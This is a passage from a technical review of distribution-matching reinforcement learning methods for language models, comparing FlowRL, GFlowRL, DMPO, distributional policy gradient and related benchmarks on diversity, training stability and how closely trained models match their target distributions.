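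The baselines are also a problem. Zhu and colleagues used the official recipes of veRL, a reinforcement learning library, with the same learning rate and batch size for every method. They don't give the strength of any KL penalty or describe a search over it. *GFlowRL*, which repeats their baseline scores, lists a KL coefficient of zero for GRPO. If that also holds for the original runs, they compared a method that has a target distribution, even if a sharp one, with a method that has none. They didn't include GRPO with a well-chosen penalty, which kept nearly as much coverage as the best distribution-matching method in the Lean experiments of Kruszewski and colleagues.

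### Matching probabilities within a group

*Beyond Mode Collapse*, published in May 2026, attributes the loss of variety in both FlowRL and GRPO to reverse KL. It argues that reward maximization is the limit of reverse KL minimization as the temperature goes to zero. It considers forward KL the right objective but intractable, although distributional policy gradient already minimizes it by reweighting samples.

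The paper's own method, Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), compares probabilities only within each group of eight sampled responses. With rᵢ for the reward of response i and ℓᵢ for its average log-probability per token, it computes

pᵢ = exp(15 · rᵢ) / Σ exp(15 · rⱼ),  qᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σ exp(ℓⱼ).

The sums run over the group, so the normalizer is easy to compute. DMPO adds twice the average of (pᵢ − qᵢ)² to the GRPO loss. It uses squared error because the gradient of forward KL can become very large when some qᵢ is close to zero. The target contains no reference model, and the runs used no KL penalty.

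The main test used images of ten hard graph optimization problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. A valid response earned a score for its quality relative to a conventional solver's solution, and an invalid response scored zero. The last column gives the average on the six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Valid solutions | Quality | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.7% | 38.4% | 42.5% |
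| FlowRL | 58.6% | 38.9% | 40.2% |
| GRPO with a pass@k reward | 62.7% | 34.8% | not tested |
| DMPO | 61.9% | 43.1% | 44.5% |

On a text version of the graph problems, DMPO's quality score was 43.9%, against 40.1% for GRPO. These gains are useful but only weakly support the theory behind the method. Training on the matching term alone, without the GRPO loss, gave a quality score of 38.5%, practically the same as GRPO alone. If mode-seeking were the main problem, removing the reward-maximizing part should have helped. The gain is also sensitive to the settings. Raising the factor from 15 to 20 lowered the quality score to 38.2%, slightly below GRPO's.

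Averaging over tokens weakens the comparison of probabilities, much as it does in FlowRL. Suppose two correct responses of 1,000 tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.2 and −0.3 per token. The first is about 10⁴³ times as likely as the second, yet if they were the only two in a group, their values of q would be 0.52 and 0.48, so the matching term would treat them as almost balanced. The term can do more to separate good solutions from poor ones, which may be why it helps on problems with graded rewards. It can't restore a solution that never appears in the group.

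The paper tests variety once, and only indirectly. A model that always finds the same mediocre solution gains little quality from extra attempts. With 16 attempts, DMPO's quality score reached 58.3% and GRPO's 51.9%, while both found a valid solution at least 96% of the time. This favors DMPO, but better solutions aren't necessarily more varied. DMPO's single-attempt score in this test was 25.9%, so these figures aren't comparable with the 43.1% in the main results. DMPO had lower entropy than GRPO during training. The paper interprets this as "structured diversity", meaning different strategies carried out with confidence, but it doesn't count the strategies.

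### What a judge's diversity score measures

The direct evidence that FlowRL keeps reasoning more varied comes from ratings by GPT-4o-mini. For each of the 60 problems in AIME 2024 and 2025, it rated the diversity of approaches across 16 attempts on a scale from 1 to 5. On their conference poster, Zhu and colleagues report scores of 2.28 for FlowRL, 1.31 for PPO, 1.23 for GRPO and 1.11 for REINFORCE++, another reward-maximizing method.

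On the rubric, a score of 1 means that at least 14 of the 16 attempts use essentially the same approach, 2 means that 11 to 13 do, and 3 means that 7 to 10 do. FlowRL's score is therefore still in the range the rubric labels low diversity, and on a typical problem most of its attempts follow one approach.

Two later papers used the same rubric with other judges.

| Source | Judge | GRPO | PPO | FlowRL | The paper's own method |
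|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 1.23 | 1.31 | 2.28 | FlowRL |
| *GFlowRL* | o4-mini | 1.21 | 1.15 | 2.64 | 3.93 |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.93 | not tested | not tested | 4.05 |

*GFlowRL* averaged five runs of the judge and found the same gap between FlowRL and the baselines, so the gap is unlikely to be judging noise. Two researchers worked on both papers, so the replication isn't fully independent. GRPO scores as high in the third row as the best method does in the second, but Chen and colleagues trained different models and sampled at a temperature of 1.0, so scores can be compared only within one study.

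PowerFlow received the highest diversity score in its study, even though its target for reasoning, the original model's probability raised to the fourth power, deliberately makes common responses more common. With up to 256 attempts per problem on the Olympiad benchmark, the untrained model caught up with or overtook both PowerFlow and GRPO, so a high diversity score from the judge doesn't indicate better coverage.

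The judge also rates wrong attempts along with correct ones, so sixteen different mistakes would earn a 5. FlowRL's models answer only 13% of the AIME problems correctly at 7B and 23% at 32B, which means most of the variety in the score comes from failed attempts. The judge is also instructed to look for subtle differences in method. We can't tell from the result how much of the original variety FlowRL kept, because Zhu and colleagues didn't score the untrained model.

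The worked example has a similar limitation, because it compares only one response from each model. On a problem about boxes with a fixed surface area and volume, the GRPO model applied the same inequality three times and got stuck, while the FlowRL model assumed that two sides were equal, derived a cubic equation and solved it. The example shows repetition within one GRPO response, but not whether the model would write the same solution in all 16 attempts.

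The simplest control is to raise the sampling temperature, and the paper's results suggest how much accuracy that would lose. With 64 answers per problem, going from 0.6 to 1.0 lowered average accuracy from 23.0% to 18.2% for the untrained 7B model, from 35.4% to 34.6% for FlowRL, and from 32.8% to 32.4% for GRPO. Temperature has little effect when a model already puts nearly all its probability on one next token, so training has probably made both models much more concentrated, FlowRL slightly less so. GRPO could therefore have been sampled at 1.0 or higher with almost no loss of accuracy, but Zhu and colleagues don't report how diverse its answers are at those temperatures.

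## What makes training unstable, and what steadies it?

Matching a target distribution adds two sources of instability to those of ordinary reinforcement learning. Training uses weights based on comparing the policy with a target it may still be far from, and it has to estimate a normalizer. Noisy gradients, stale samples and a gradual loss of variety also affect PPO and GRPO. Most remedies limit how much a single response can change the policy, and some also weaken the training signal that moves the policy toward the target.

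### When one sample outweighs the rest

Distributional policy gradient multiplies each response's update by P(y)/q(y), its unnormalized target probability divided by its probability under the model that produced it. If a few of these weights are much larger than the others, most of the batch hardly counts. The effective sample size measures this. For n weights it is

(w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²),

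which equals n when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when one of them dominates.

In the earlier example of a policy that had become too narrow, the weights divided by Z were 0.65 for A and 7.02 for B. In a batch of eight responses with seven As and one B, the B carries 61% of the total weight, and the effective sample size is 2.6. About two in three batches of this size contain no B, so the policy usually gets no signal that B is too rare, and then gets a large update when a B appears. If the policy's probability of B fell to 0.001, B's weight would be 351, and a batch with one B would have an effective sample size barely above 1.

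Khalifa and colleagues replace the proposal only when the policy is closer to the target than the current proposal is, which helps here. In the example, the forward KL from the target is 0.46 to the narrow policy but only 0.09 to the reference model, so the algorithm would keep sampling from the reference model. No weight would then exceed 1.17, and a typical batch of four As, two Bs, one C and one D would have an effective sample size of 6.6.

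The rule requires a second copy of the model in memory. To avoid that in α-DPG, Kruszewski and colleagues always sample from the policy and clip the pseudo-reward, (p/π)^(1−α) − 1, at 10. They report that without clipping, training is unstable when α is about 0.5 or less. At low α, the pseudo-reward grows faster as p/π rises, reaching the limit at a ratio of 11 when α = 0 and 121 when α = 0.5, compared with about 26 billion when α = 0.9. Clipping also slows the recovery of the correct answers that most need it, because at α = 0 an answer the policy writes 351 times too rarely gets the same pseudo-reward as one it writes 11 times too rarely.

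They also keep each problem's estimated normalizer above 0.0001 to avoid dividing by almost zero. Using the same four responses for this estimate and for the update also steadies training. With fresh samples, the four values of p/π average exactly 1 unless the 0.0001 minimum applies, so none can exceed 4. The limit of 10 should therefore matter mainly when samples are slightly stale or the normalizer comes from other data.

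### A baseline for distribution matching

The weights P/π are never negative, so plain distributional policy gradient raises the probability of almost every response it samples, including A, which is already too common. It corrects the balance only because it raises B more. Korbak and colleagues borrowed the standard remedy from reinforcement learning and subtracted a baseline. The average of P/π is Z for every policy, so they used Z itself:

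(P(y)/π(y) − Z) · ∇log π(y).

The multipliers in the example, divided by Z, become −0.35 for A, 6.02 for B, 0.61 for C and −1.00 for D. Sampling an A now lowers its probability. The average update stays the same because Z is a constant and ∇log π(y) averages to zero. When the samples come from an older proposal q, the baseline becomes Z · π(y)/q(y), which also leaves the average update unchanged. Z is fixed throughout training, so its estimate can pool samples from the whole run, whereas PPO and GRPO have to re-estimate their baselines as the policy changes.

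In the example, this baseline cuts the gradient's variance by about 30% for a model with one adjustable score per response. Nearly all the remaining variance comes from B, so a baseline doesn't replace clipping or a better proposal. It helps most near the target. When the policy matches the target, every weight P/π equals Z, so the baseline makes every update zero. Without it, each batch would still move the policy in a random direction.

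*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar contrast for distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher. When the two already match, fine-tuning on the teacher's samples still produces noisy gradients, while the reverse KL gradient on the student's own samples is exactly zero for every batch. But when the student is far from the teacher and often generates responses to which the teacher assigns very low probability, the large log-ratios of those responses can make the reverse KL gradient noisier by an arbitrarily large factor.

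Korbak and colleagues tested the baseline on ten tasks with small GPT-2 models. One task required the word "amazing" in every text. With the baseline and batches of 256, training took 1 million samples to reach the point where half of the texts contained the word. With batches of 2,048, it took 4 million. Without the baseline, training with batches of 256 never reached half. The baseline also made the training curves smoother and brought the policies closer to their targets.

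PPO and GRPO also have noisy gradients. Korbak and colleagues note that, at any given moment, estimating the distributional policy gradient from a batch is the same statistical problem as estimating an ordinary policy gradient. In their experiments, reward maximization with a KL penalty was very unstable, even more so than distributional policy gradient without a baseline. But PPO and GRPO avoid weights in the hundreds because they compare the policy only with a slightly older copy of itself.

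### The learned normalizer

Trajectory balance avoids importance weights but needs an estimate of log Z for each prompt. FlowRL trains a small network to predict it. *GFlowRL*, a paper from Microsoft Research, argues that this network is the main obstacle to using GFlowNet methods on large models. The policy starts from a pretrained model and needs only small changes, while the new network has to learn a complicated quantity from scratch in a few hundred steps.

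Its first piece of evidence is gradient size over 421 steps of training a 7B model on mathematics. The FlowRL figures come from FlowRL's public training log.

| | Median norm | Mean norm | Largest norm | Steps above 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowRL | 1,140 | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 9.6 × 10¹⁶ | 55 |
| GRPO | 0.20 | 0.24 | below 6.2 | 0 |
| GFlowRL | 0.04 | 0.07 | below 6.2 | 0 |

FlowRL still learned, probably because of gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient with a norm above a set limit. *GFlowRL* lists a limit of 1 in its settings. FlowRL's smallest norm was 158, so that limit would have shrunk every gradient, and a norm of 10¹⁶ would have moved the policy no further than a norm of 1. Clipping preserves the gradient's direction, though, so a few extreme responses can still determine the direction of an entire batch's update.

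The second piece of evidence is that replacing the learned log Ẑ with random numbers hardly changed the 7B model's accuracy. Like any baseline, a random number that doesn't depend on the response cancels out of the average update on fresh samples. The random numbers do add noise, but very little. FlowRL's normalized rewards have an average square of 1, which becomes 225 when the rewards are multiplied by 15. Random numbers with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 add only 1.25 to that.

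The cancellation isn't perfect in FlowRL because dividing by length makes the multiplier vary with the response, and because slightly stale samples no longer average to zero. Either effect might contribute to the random version's lower accuracy at 32B.

The same calculation casts doubt on the claim that the normalizer causes the gradient explosions. A log Ẑ near 0.5 changes the gap too little to raise the gradient norm from 1,000 to 10¹⁶. The spikes could come from the normalizer network's own gradients, if the logged norms include them, or from the policy's log-probabilities. Gradient norms from the random-number run would help settle this, but the paper reports them only for the methods in the table and for a variant of GFlowRL.

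A version with a constant normalizer reached only 25.3% accuracy, little better than the 23.0% before training. This is hard to reconcile with the random-number test, because a constant cancels in the same way and should do at least as well as random noise around a constant. The runs probably differed in some other way, such as whether the rewards were centered around zero.

### How GFlowRL replaces it

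GFlowRL replaces the network with the group average used by Bartoldson and colleagues, computed using the probabilities from the policy copy that generated the responses. The average needs no extra parameters.

The method then clips each response's gap before squaring it. Suppose two of eight responses are correct, the policy still equals the reference model, and the temperature β is 0.125, the paper's default (written there as its inverse, 8). The estimate of log Z is then the average of r/β, which is 2, so the gap is −6 for a correct response and 2 for a wrong one. The paper presents clipping as protection against outliers, but it lists bounds of −0.2 and 0.28. If those bounds apply to the gap, clipping changes every gap in this example, to −0.2 for correct responses and 0.28 for wrong ones. The update then depends on whether a response is correct and hardly at all on the temperature.

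This would explain why accuracy changes little with temperature. After 100 training steps it was 37.9% at a temperature of 1, 38.2% at 0.125 and 36.4% at 0.067. It also means GFlowRL behaves much like an ordinary policy gradient for most of training. The paper proves that clipping doesn't move the ideal solution, since every gap is zero there, but that matters only if training gets close to it. The bounds also seem to work the opposite way from the paper's description. A positive gap lowers probabilities in this loss, whereas the paper says the wider upper bound leaves more room to raise them.

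Without clipping, the 7B GFlowRL model's average accuracy fell from 40.9% to 37.0%, and its mean gradient norm rose about sixfold, to 0.60. Unclipped GFlowRL still has far smaller gradients than FlowRL but is only 1.4 points more accurate, so most of GFlowRL's accuracy gain over FlowRL comes with clipping rather than with the new normalizer.

| Average on six mathematics tests | Before training | GRPO | FlowRL | GFlowRL |
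|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0% | 32.5% | 35.6% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.7% | 38.3% | 48.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74.5% | 75.8% | diverged | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 81.3% | 82.4% | diverged | 83.4% |

The comparison in the first two rows isn't quite fair, because the paper lists a setting of 16 responses per prompt, while its FlowRL and GRPO scores match those of Zhu and colleagues, who used 8.

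The last two models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token (3 billion of 30 billion in one and 22 billion of 235 billion in the other). Small numerical differences between generation and training can send the same token through different parts of the network, which makes even new samples slightly off-policy. FlowRL produced no usable model at either size. It also failed to converge in another test with a noisier and sparser reward, where GFlowRL trained steadily.

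GRPO improved both mixture models without diverging, so the failure is specific to FlowRL. The normalizer may not be the cause, because GFlowRL not only drops the normalizer network but also adds clipping and a different correction for stale samples. Adding both changes to FlowRL while keeping its network would separate the causes. The stability test at 235B was also short. GFlowRL ran for only 30 steps because of limited hardware, compared with 100 for GRPO, and FlowRL's explosions at 7B began only at step 106. A 400-step run on programming problems with the 30B model, which reached a Codeforces rating of 1999, is better evidence of stability.

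A separate test used a mixture of three Gaussians in 100 dimensions as the target. GRPO matched the target best after 100 steps, but by step 500 it had collapsed onto one of the three. At that point GFlowRL covered several peaks, while FlowRL was still producing nearly uniform samples, whether its normalizer was learned or random. FlowRL appears to have learned slowly, as one would expect with a poor baseline.

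GFlowRL's steadier training didn't lower its diversity score. A language-model judge gave it 3.93, the highest score in the comparison. The paper reports a variance of about 0.53 across five runs of the judge. GFlowRL also solved 58.1% of LiveCodeBench problems at least once in 16 attempts, but that is only five more problems than FlowRL solved, a much smaller lead than the judge's scores suggest. If clipping leaves the target so little influence, the extra variety may come from smaller updates rather than from matching a distribution.

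### Long responses and stale samples

A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so both the trajectory balance gap and the gradient of the log-probability can grow with length. The update multiplies the two, so a response with ten times as many tokens can produce an update up to a hundred times as large. Zhu and colleagues say that earlier GFlowNet work didn't have this problem because it used short sequences. They divide the log-ratio by length, which steadies the gradients but protects variety less, as the previous section explained.

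Length is an even bigger problem for importance weights, because the weight of a response is a product of one ratio per token. If the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, a standard approximation puts the effective sample size at 90% of the batch for 40 tokens, the length of Go and colleagues' texts. It falls to 8% for 1,024 tokens, the limit in the Lean experiments, and to about a billionth for FlowRL's 8,192 tokens. Real ratios aren't independent, but the calculation suggests why a method that works on sentences shouldn't be expected to work unchanged on long chains of reasoning.

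PPO and GRPO have the same difficulty whenever they reuse samples from an older policy. They usually apply and limit the correction separately for each token, which keeps the weights small but no longer corrects for the probability of the whole response. Shah and colleagues found that policy-gradient training on much older samples can become unstable without a KL penalty.

FlowRL instead gives the whole response a single clipped weight. Removing that weight lowered the 7B model's accuracy by about nine points. Scores fell on all six benchmarks, including from 15.4% to 6.3% on AIME 2024 and from 67.0% to 57.0% on MATH-500. An alternative that combines a GFlowNet loss with the PPO loss averaged 33.7%, about two points below FlowRL.

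Zhu and colleagues conclude that correcting for stale samples is critical, but it is odd that such a restricted weight matters so much. If every token in an 8,192-token response becomes just 0.01% more likely, the response becomes 2.3 times as likely. For long responses, the weight must therefore be at its upper or lower limit most of the time, where it indicates whether a response has become more or less likely, but not by how much. Repeating the comparison with several random seeds would show how much of the nine-point drop is due to chance.

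Some staleness is accidental, because the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them can compute slightly different probabilities for the same text. To reduce this mismatch, Kruszewski and colleagues trained with α-DPG in float16, a number format with smaller rounding errors than the more common bfloat16.

### Sharply peaked rewards

Lowering the temperature β makes the target more peaked, so any method that weights samples by exp(r/β) depends on fewer of them. For example, a batch of 100 responses from the reference model might contain one correct response with a reward of 1 and 99 others with a reward of 0. At β = 1, the effective sample size is 97. At β = 0.1, the correct response weighs 22,000 times as much as each of the others, and the effective sample size is 1.01.

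Trajectory balance has no such weights, but its gaps contain r/β, so lowering the temperature from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the initial gaps ten times as large. Optimizers that rescale gradients offset much of this increase, but the policy still has to move much further before the gaps close.

There is little evidence that peaked rewards cause instability in practice. FlowRL's accuracy was lowest at the highest temperature tested, 0.2, and almost the same at 0.067 and 0.033. GFlowRL's accuracy varied by less than 2 points over a fifteenfold range of temperatures, perhaps because of clipping.

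The rewards in Ho and colleagues' Lean experiments were very uneven. A complete proof had a log-reward of 0, and an attempt that ended in an error had −15 or less, so the target distribution made a complete proof at least 3 million times as likely as a failed one, before accounting for the reference model. They trained a 350-million-parameter model for 2,000 steps, and in one run the loss became unstable around step 1,000.

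That run was the only one with a replay buffer, which it sampled from about half of the time. Two other GFlowNet runs used only new attempts and the known proof, which every run included in its batches. Neither became unstable, even though one used a simpler reward with no partial credit for promising but incomplete proofs. Ho and colleagues therefore link the instability to replay, and suggest correcting for the difference between old and new samples or choosing more carefully what to replay.

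Their learned normalizer may have made replay riskier, because errors in log Ẑ don't cancel on old samples. This is only a guess, since they didn't combine replay with another estimate of the normalizer.

Steady loss curves also didn't guarantee steady results. The run with the simpler reward solved 9 of the 20 test theorems about two-thirds of the way through training, then solved fewer. But a change of one or two theorems out of 20 is weak evidence.

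### When the target drifts

Training can also fail slowly, without any spike in the loss. Huang and colleagues study this in reinforcement learning with a checker and no KL penalty. They describe the model as being trained to match its own current policy restricted to correct answers, so the target can move as the model changes. An ideal update raises the probability of every correct answer to a prompt by the same factor, which leaves the target unchanged. Real updates use small batches, so some correct answers gain more than others by chance. The next target includes this error, and nothing corrects it.

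Random sampling can reduce a model's entropy even when every answer earns the same reward. If a model repeatedly trains on its own samples, each with a reward of 1, the average update is zero, so no answer has a systematic advantage. Suppose there are two answers, each with probability 0.5, and each round moves 0.1 of probability toward one of them at random. After one round the split is 60 to 40 in favor of one answer, and entropy has fallen from 0.693 to 0.673. After two rounds the split is either 70 to 30 or back to even, and average entropy is 0.652. Average entropy falls because a step away from an even split loses more entropy than a step back regains.

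Huang and colleagues prove that noise lowers expected entropy at each step if entropy is a concave function of the model's parameters along the update. In a model with two answers and one adjustable score for each, this condition holds only until the more common answer reaches a probability of about 82%. The theorem therefore explains how an imbalance can start, but not why a model would end up giving a single answer.

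They also tested giving every sample a reward of −1. The theory predicts that entropy still falls on average, even though punishing common answers the most should make outputs more varied. It also implies that the occasional drops should be especially large, and the experiments showed such drops.

According to the theory, baselines also limit drift. If every response in a group is correct, each reward equals GRPO's group average, so there is no update and no drift. Without a baseline, such a group would keep adding noise. In Huang and colleagues' runs, the baselines consistently reduced the loss of entropy, and rewards at the end of training were similar with and without them.

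This drift adds to the feedback loop that Sinha and colleagues describe, which favors common answers even without sampling noise. PPO and GRPO without a penalty are exposed to both. Methods with a fixed target also have noisy updates, but they push an answer that becomes too rare by chance back toward its target share. Reward-weighted regression loses this protection when it keeps sampling from the latest model.

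A fall in total entropy isn't proof of drift. For a policy with accuracy s, total entropy is

s · (entropy among correct answers) + (1 − s) · (entropy among wrong answers) + a term of at most 0.69.

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. Suppose wrong answers have an entropy of 80 and correct ones 20, and accuracy rises from 50% to 80%. Total entropy falls from 50.7 to 32.5 even if the correct answers stay just as varied. If a study reports only total entropy, readers can't distinguish this harmless decline from a collapse.

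An ordinary KL penalty resists both changes, because it also discourages the policy from dropping wrong answers. Huang and colleagues propose conditional KL, which compares the policy with the reference model only on correct answers, so wrong answers aren't penalized. For each correct response in a group, it takes log(π/π_ref) and subtracts the average over the correct responses. If three correct responses have log-ratios of 0.5, 0.5 and 2.0, the results are −0.5, −0.5 and 1.0. The third response is penalized because its log-ratio is above the average, and the other two get a bonus.

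When training maximizes accuracy with a conditional KL penalty of any positive strength, the optimal policy is the filtered distribution of Kruszewski and colleagues. This policy has perfect accuracy and zero conditional KL, so maximizing accuracy no longer conflicts with minimizing the penalty. With an ordinary KL penalty, the optimal policy still gives some probability to wrong answers.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the MATH dataset for up to 20 epochs. Conditional KL of strength 1 preserved the distribution of correct answers about as well as ordinary KL of strength 0.3, and was consistently more accurate. Conditional KL also had better pass@k on three mathematics tests than ordinary KL of similar strength. Training without a KL penalty was more accurate on problems like those in the training set but collapsed on the hardest test.

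The method protects hard problems least, although losing one approach would matter most on problems the model rarely solves. With n correct answers in a group of G, the average strength of the penalty is proportional to (n − 1)/G. In a group of eight, this factor is 7/8 if all the answers are correct, 1/8 if two are, and zero if only one is, so a single correct answer gets no protection.

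## How closely do trained models match the distribution they were given?

In direct tests, trained models come close to a target distribution that only sets the proportions of a few kinds of answer, provided they already produce every kind. They stay far from target distributions over whole texts, especially when those texts are rare. Diversity scores can't measure how closely a model matches its target, because a model can produce varied answers in the wrong proportions.

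### Diversity and fidelity

Diversity is how spread out the outputs are, while fidelity is how close their probabilities are to the target's. In the four-response example at β = 0.1, the target gives A 58.5% and C 6.5%. A policy that swaps these two shares has the same entropy as the target, 0.86, but writes C nine times as often as it should. A policy that gives all four responses equal probability has a higher entropy, 1.39, but writes the bad response D a quarter of the time. A policy can also have high fidelity without diversity. At β = 0.001, small reward gaps make the target extremely lopsided, so a policy that always writes the better of two responses matches it almost perfectly.

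Matching proportions matters most when a model stands in for something random, such as customers in an economic simulation. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tested existing models by asking for single random draws, for instance from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 18, and comparing 100 answers per task with the true distribution. The statistical test rejects only large mismatches, yet no model passed more than 40% of the 448 tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 15%, and the far smaller Qwen3.5-2B passed 18%.

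A diversity score can also barely change when coverage changes a great deal. In *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023), a modified training recipe found 867 modes on a molecule task, while the standard one found 140. The diversity of the 100 best molecules was nearly the same, at 0.55 and 0.52.

### What a direct test needs

Computing the KL divergence between a model and its target in either direction requires the normalizer Z, and a reliable forward KL also requires samples from the target. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues stress that forward KL, not reverse KL, reveals dropped modes, since a policy's own samples provide little evidence about outputs it never produces. The original GFlowNet paper, *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*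 (2021), acknowledges that a match is hard to demonstrate in a large domain and offers indirect measures instead.

A low training loss doesn't prove a match either. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, prove a bound that for text and trajectory balance becomes

KL(π‖p) + KL(p‖π) ≤ c · √(K · E[δ²]).

Here δ is the trajectory balance gap, averaged over the training samples, and c is the sum of |π(y) − p(y)| over all responses, which is at most 2. K is the largest ratio of a response's share of that sum to its share of the training samples. It is therefore very large if training rarely samples a response whose probability under the policy is far from the target. For example, the target might split evenly between two answers while the policy gives one of them a probability of 0.1%. If log Ẑ makes the gap zero on the answer the policy usually gives,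 the average squared gap on fresh samples from the policy is 0.05, even though the forward KL is 2.8. On an even mix of both answers, the average squared gap is 24.

A direct test therefore requires a target with known probabilities. This is possible with artificial targets such as the mixture of three Gaussians, but much harder with ordinary text.

### PosteriorBench

Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, solve the problem by brute force. Their target is a model's own distribution restricted to responses with some property, such as containing a swear word. The filtered target in the Lean experiments has the same form, with correctness as the property. The motive is safety testing, where developers want realistic examples of misbehavior that is too rare to appear in ordinary tests.

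The exact target samples come from a pool of one billion responses from Qwen3.5-0.8B, with 50 million responses of up to 50 tokens for each of 20 prompts. Simple text searches labeled every response for seven properties, including an em dash, a Chinese character, profanity and a mention of goblins. Each of the 21 tasks pairs a prompt with a property. Responses to that prompt with the property, called hits, are exact samples from the task's target distribution, and their frequency is an estimate of Z. The chance of a hit ranges from about 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000 across the tasks.

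Xun and colleagues first check that at least 10% of 1,024 responses from the trained sampler are hits. A sampler that falls short gets the same very poor score as one that always repeats a single fixed hit. For samplers that pass, they compare the distribution of hits alone with the target. They compute forward KL on 250 target samples held back from training and reverse KL on up to 128 of the sampler's own hits. Each response's contribution to the forward average is capped at 50. A forward KL of 10 means that a typical target response is about 22,000 times less likely among the sampler's hits than it should be.

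For GFlowNet fine-tuning, the reward of a hit is its probability under the original model. The reward of a miss is 10⁻⁸ times its probability rather than 0, because the loss takes the logarithm of the reward and log 0 is undefined. Sampling in proportion to these rewards gives the usual target for rewards of 1 and 0 at β ≈ 0.054. A model that matched this target exactly would produce hits more than 99.9% of the time, even on the rarest task. Training uses subtrajectory balance on fresh responses and on a replay buffer of high-reward ones.

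The baseline simply filters samples from the original model. The comparison includes two versions of distributional policy gradient, one by Khalifa and colleagues that samples from an older proposal distribution and one by Go and colleagues that samples from the current policy. Contrastive twist learning, by Zhao and colleagues, keeps the model frozen and trains a small network to shift each next-token probability toward responses that end up as hits. The table shows each method's average over 63 runs at about 500,000 inferences, where an inference is one generated response, one probability calculation or one gradient computation.

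| Method | Failed runs | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Median hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0 | 10.0 | 17.2 | 24% |
| GFlowNet | 10 | 13.5 | 20.5 | 91% |
| Contrastive twist learning | 6 | 18.6 | 19.2 | 44% |
| Distributional policy gradient, older proposal | 2 | 22.7 | 26.8 | 29% |
| Distributional policy gradient, current policy | 19 | 36.4 | 68.1 | 21% |

A Jensen–Shannon version of the last method had a median hit rate of 2.1%, so at least half of its runs failed. Xun and colleagues also tried methods that need no training, such as requesting the property in a system prompt. These stopped improving after about 100,000 inferences, still far from the target, and filtering matched them at about a million.

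GFlowNet fine-tuning has the second-lowest forward KL, 13.5, of which its ten failures contribute 7.9. Xun and colleagues attribute the failures to rarity, since the training methods learn from hits they happen to draw, and on the eight rarest tasks the original model produces a hit less than once in 10,000 samples. All the failures at this budget were on properties with a probability below 1%, most of them below 0.01%. A fresh GFlowNet response takes two inferences, so on a property with a probability of 0.0018%, the whole budget would yield four or five hits at the original model's rate. Lowering the required hit rate from 10% to 1% didn't reduce the number of GFlowNet failures.

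The reward may add to the problem because it can rank a miss above a hit. This happens when the miss is more than 100 million times as probable, which can easily occur with texts of 50 tokens, and the replay buffer keeps the highest-ranked texts. The original GFlowNet recipe's method for choosing among saved versions of the model has the same weakness, since it picks the one with the highest average log-reward. On 12 of the tasks, this method picked five versions that failed, while checking the hit rate first led to only one failed pick.

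A different weakness appears at larger budgets. The next table gives forward KL, reverse KL and hit rate on five tasks, from single runs at each method's largest budget.

| Property | Probability | Filtering | GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dash | 2.5% | 0.4, 0.3, 18% | 2.0, 1.4, 95% |
| Goblins | 0.011% | 2.3, 3.0, 19% | 7.8, 4.2, 96% |
| Profanity, first prompt | 0.0056% | 3.1, 4.3, 18% | 9.1, 2.8, 88% |
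| Mention of ChatGPT | 0.0051% | 2.6, 2.6, 40% | 4.8, 1.6, 94% |
| Profanity, second prompt | 0.0018% | 6.7, 6.6, 16% | 7.8, 2.7, 65% |

On the three rarest properties, the GFlowNet's successful samples are more realistic than those from filtering but cover less of the target distribution. This usually means that the model has dropped modes, although the method's developers promote it for preserving them.

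The scoring somewhat favors filtering. It compares only hits, so the untrained model would match the target perfectly and fail only because its hit rate is too low. A method therefore scores best by changing the model just enough to reach the 10% hit-rate threshold. The forward KL of the complete policy, including misses, is the forward KL on hits plus the logarithm of 1 divided by the hit rate. By that measure, the two methods tie at about 2.1 on em dashes, and the GFlowNet is slightly ahead on the rarest profanity task, at 8.2 against 8.5. Filtering is still clearly ahead on the other three tasks.

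### MaD-RL and requested proportions

In MaD-RL, Kulkarni and colleagues specify much less of the target distribution. They fix how often each category of answer should appear and leave the distribution within each category free. Their test with five short answers was the simplest case. In the main experiments, Qwen3-4B must also be correct when solving mathematics problems in five natural languages or programming problems in five programming languages. The targets are again an even split and one that excludes two of the five languages (English and Chinese for mathematics, Python and C++ for programming).

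The loss is a divergence between the requested shares and the policy's shares. With reverse KL, the reward for an answer in category c combines correctness with the pseudo-reward from f-DPG, using P* for the requested share and P̂ for the category's frequency among 16 answers to the same problem:

α · correctness + (1 − α) · log(P*(c)/P̂(c)),

with α between 0.55 and 0.90. Suppose the target is even, and 8 of the 16 solutions are in Chinese and one is in Hindi. The second term is −0.92 for a Chinese solution and 1.16 for the Hindi one. At α = 0.8, a correct Chinese solution gets 0.62 in total, and an incorrect Hindi one still gets 0.23. A variant applies the adjustment only to correct answers, but neither version was consistently better.

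Models trained with each of the four divergences came close to the even target on mathematics, with a median Jensen–Shannon divergence below 0.008. The differences between the four were clearer with the uneven target. The accuracy ranges below cover both targets and all four divergences.

| | Uneven target, reverse KL | Uneven target, squared error | Accuracy | Accuracy with correctness reward only |
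|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.0064 | 0.0218 | 80.2–84.0% | 86.7% |
| MATH | 0.0065 | 0.0291 | 38.1–45.4% | 46.7% |
| CodeContests | 0.0059 | 0.0949 | 31.7–35.2% | 37.9% |

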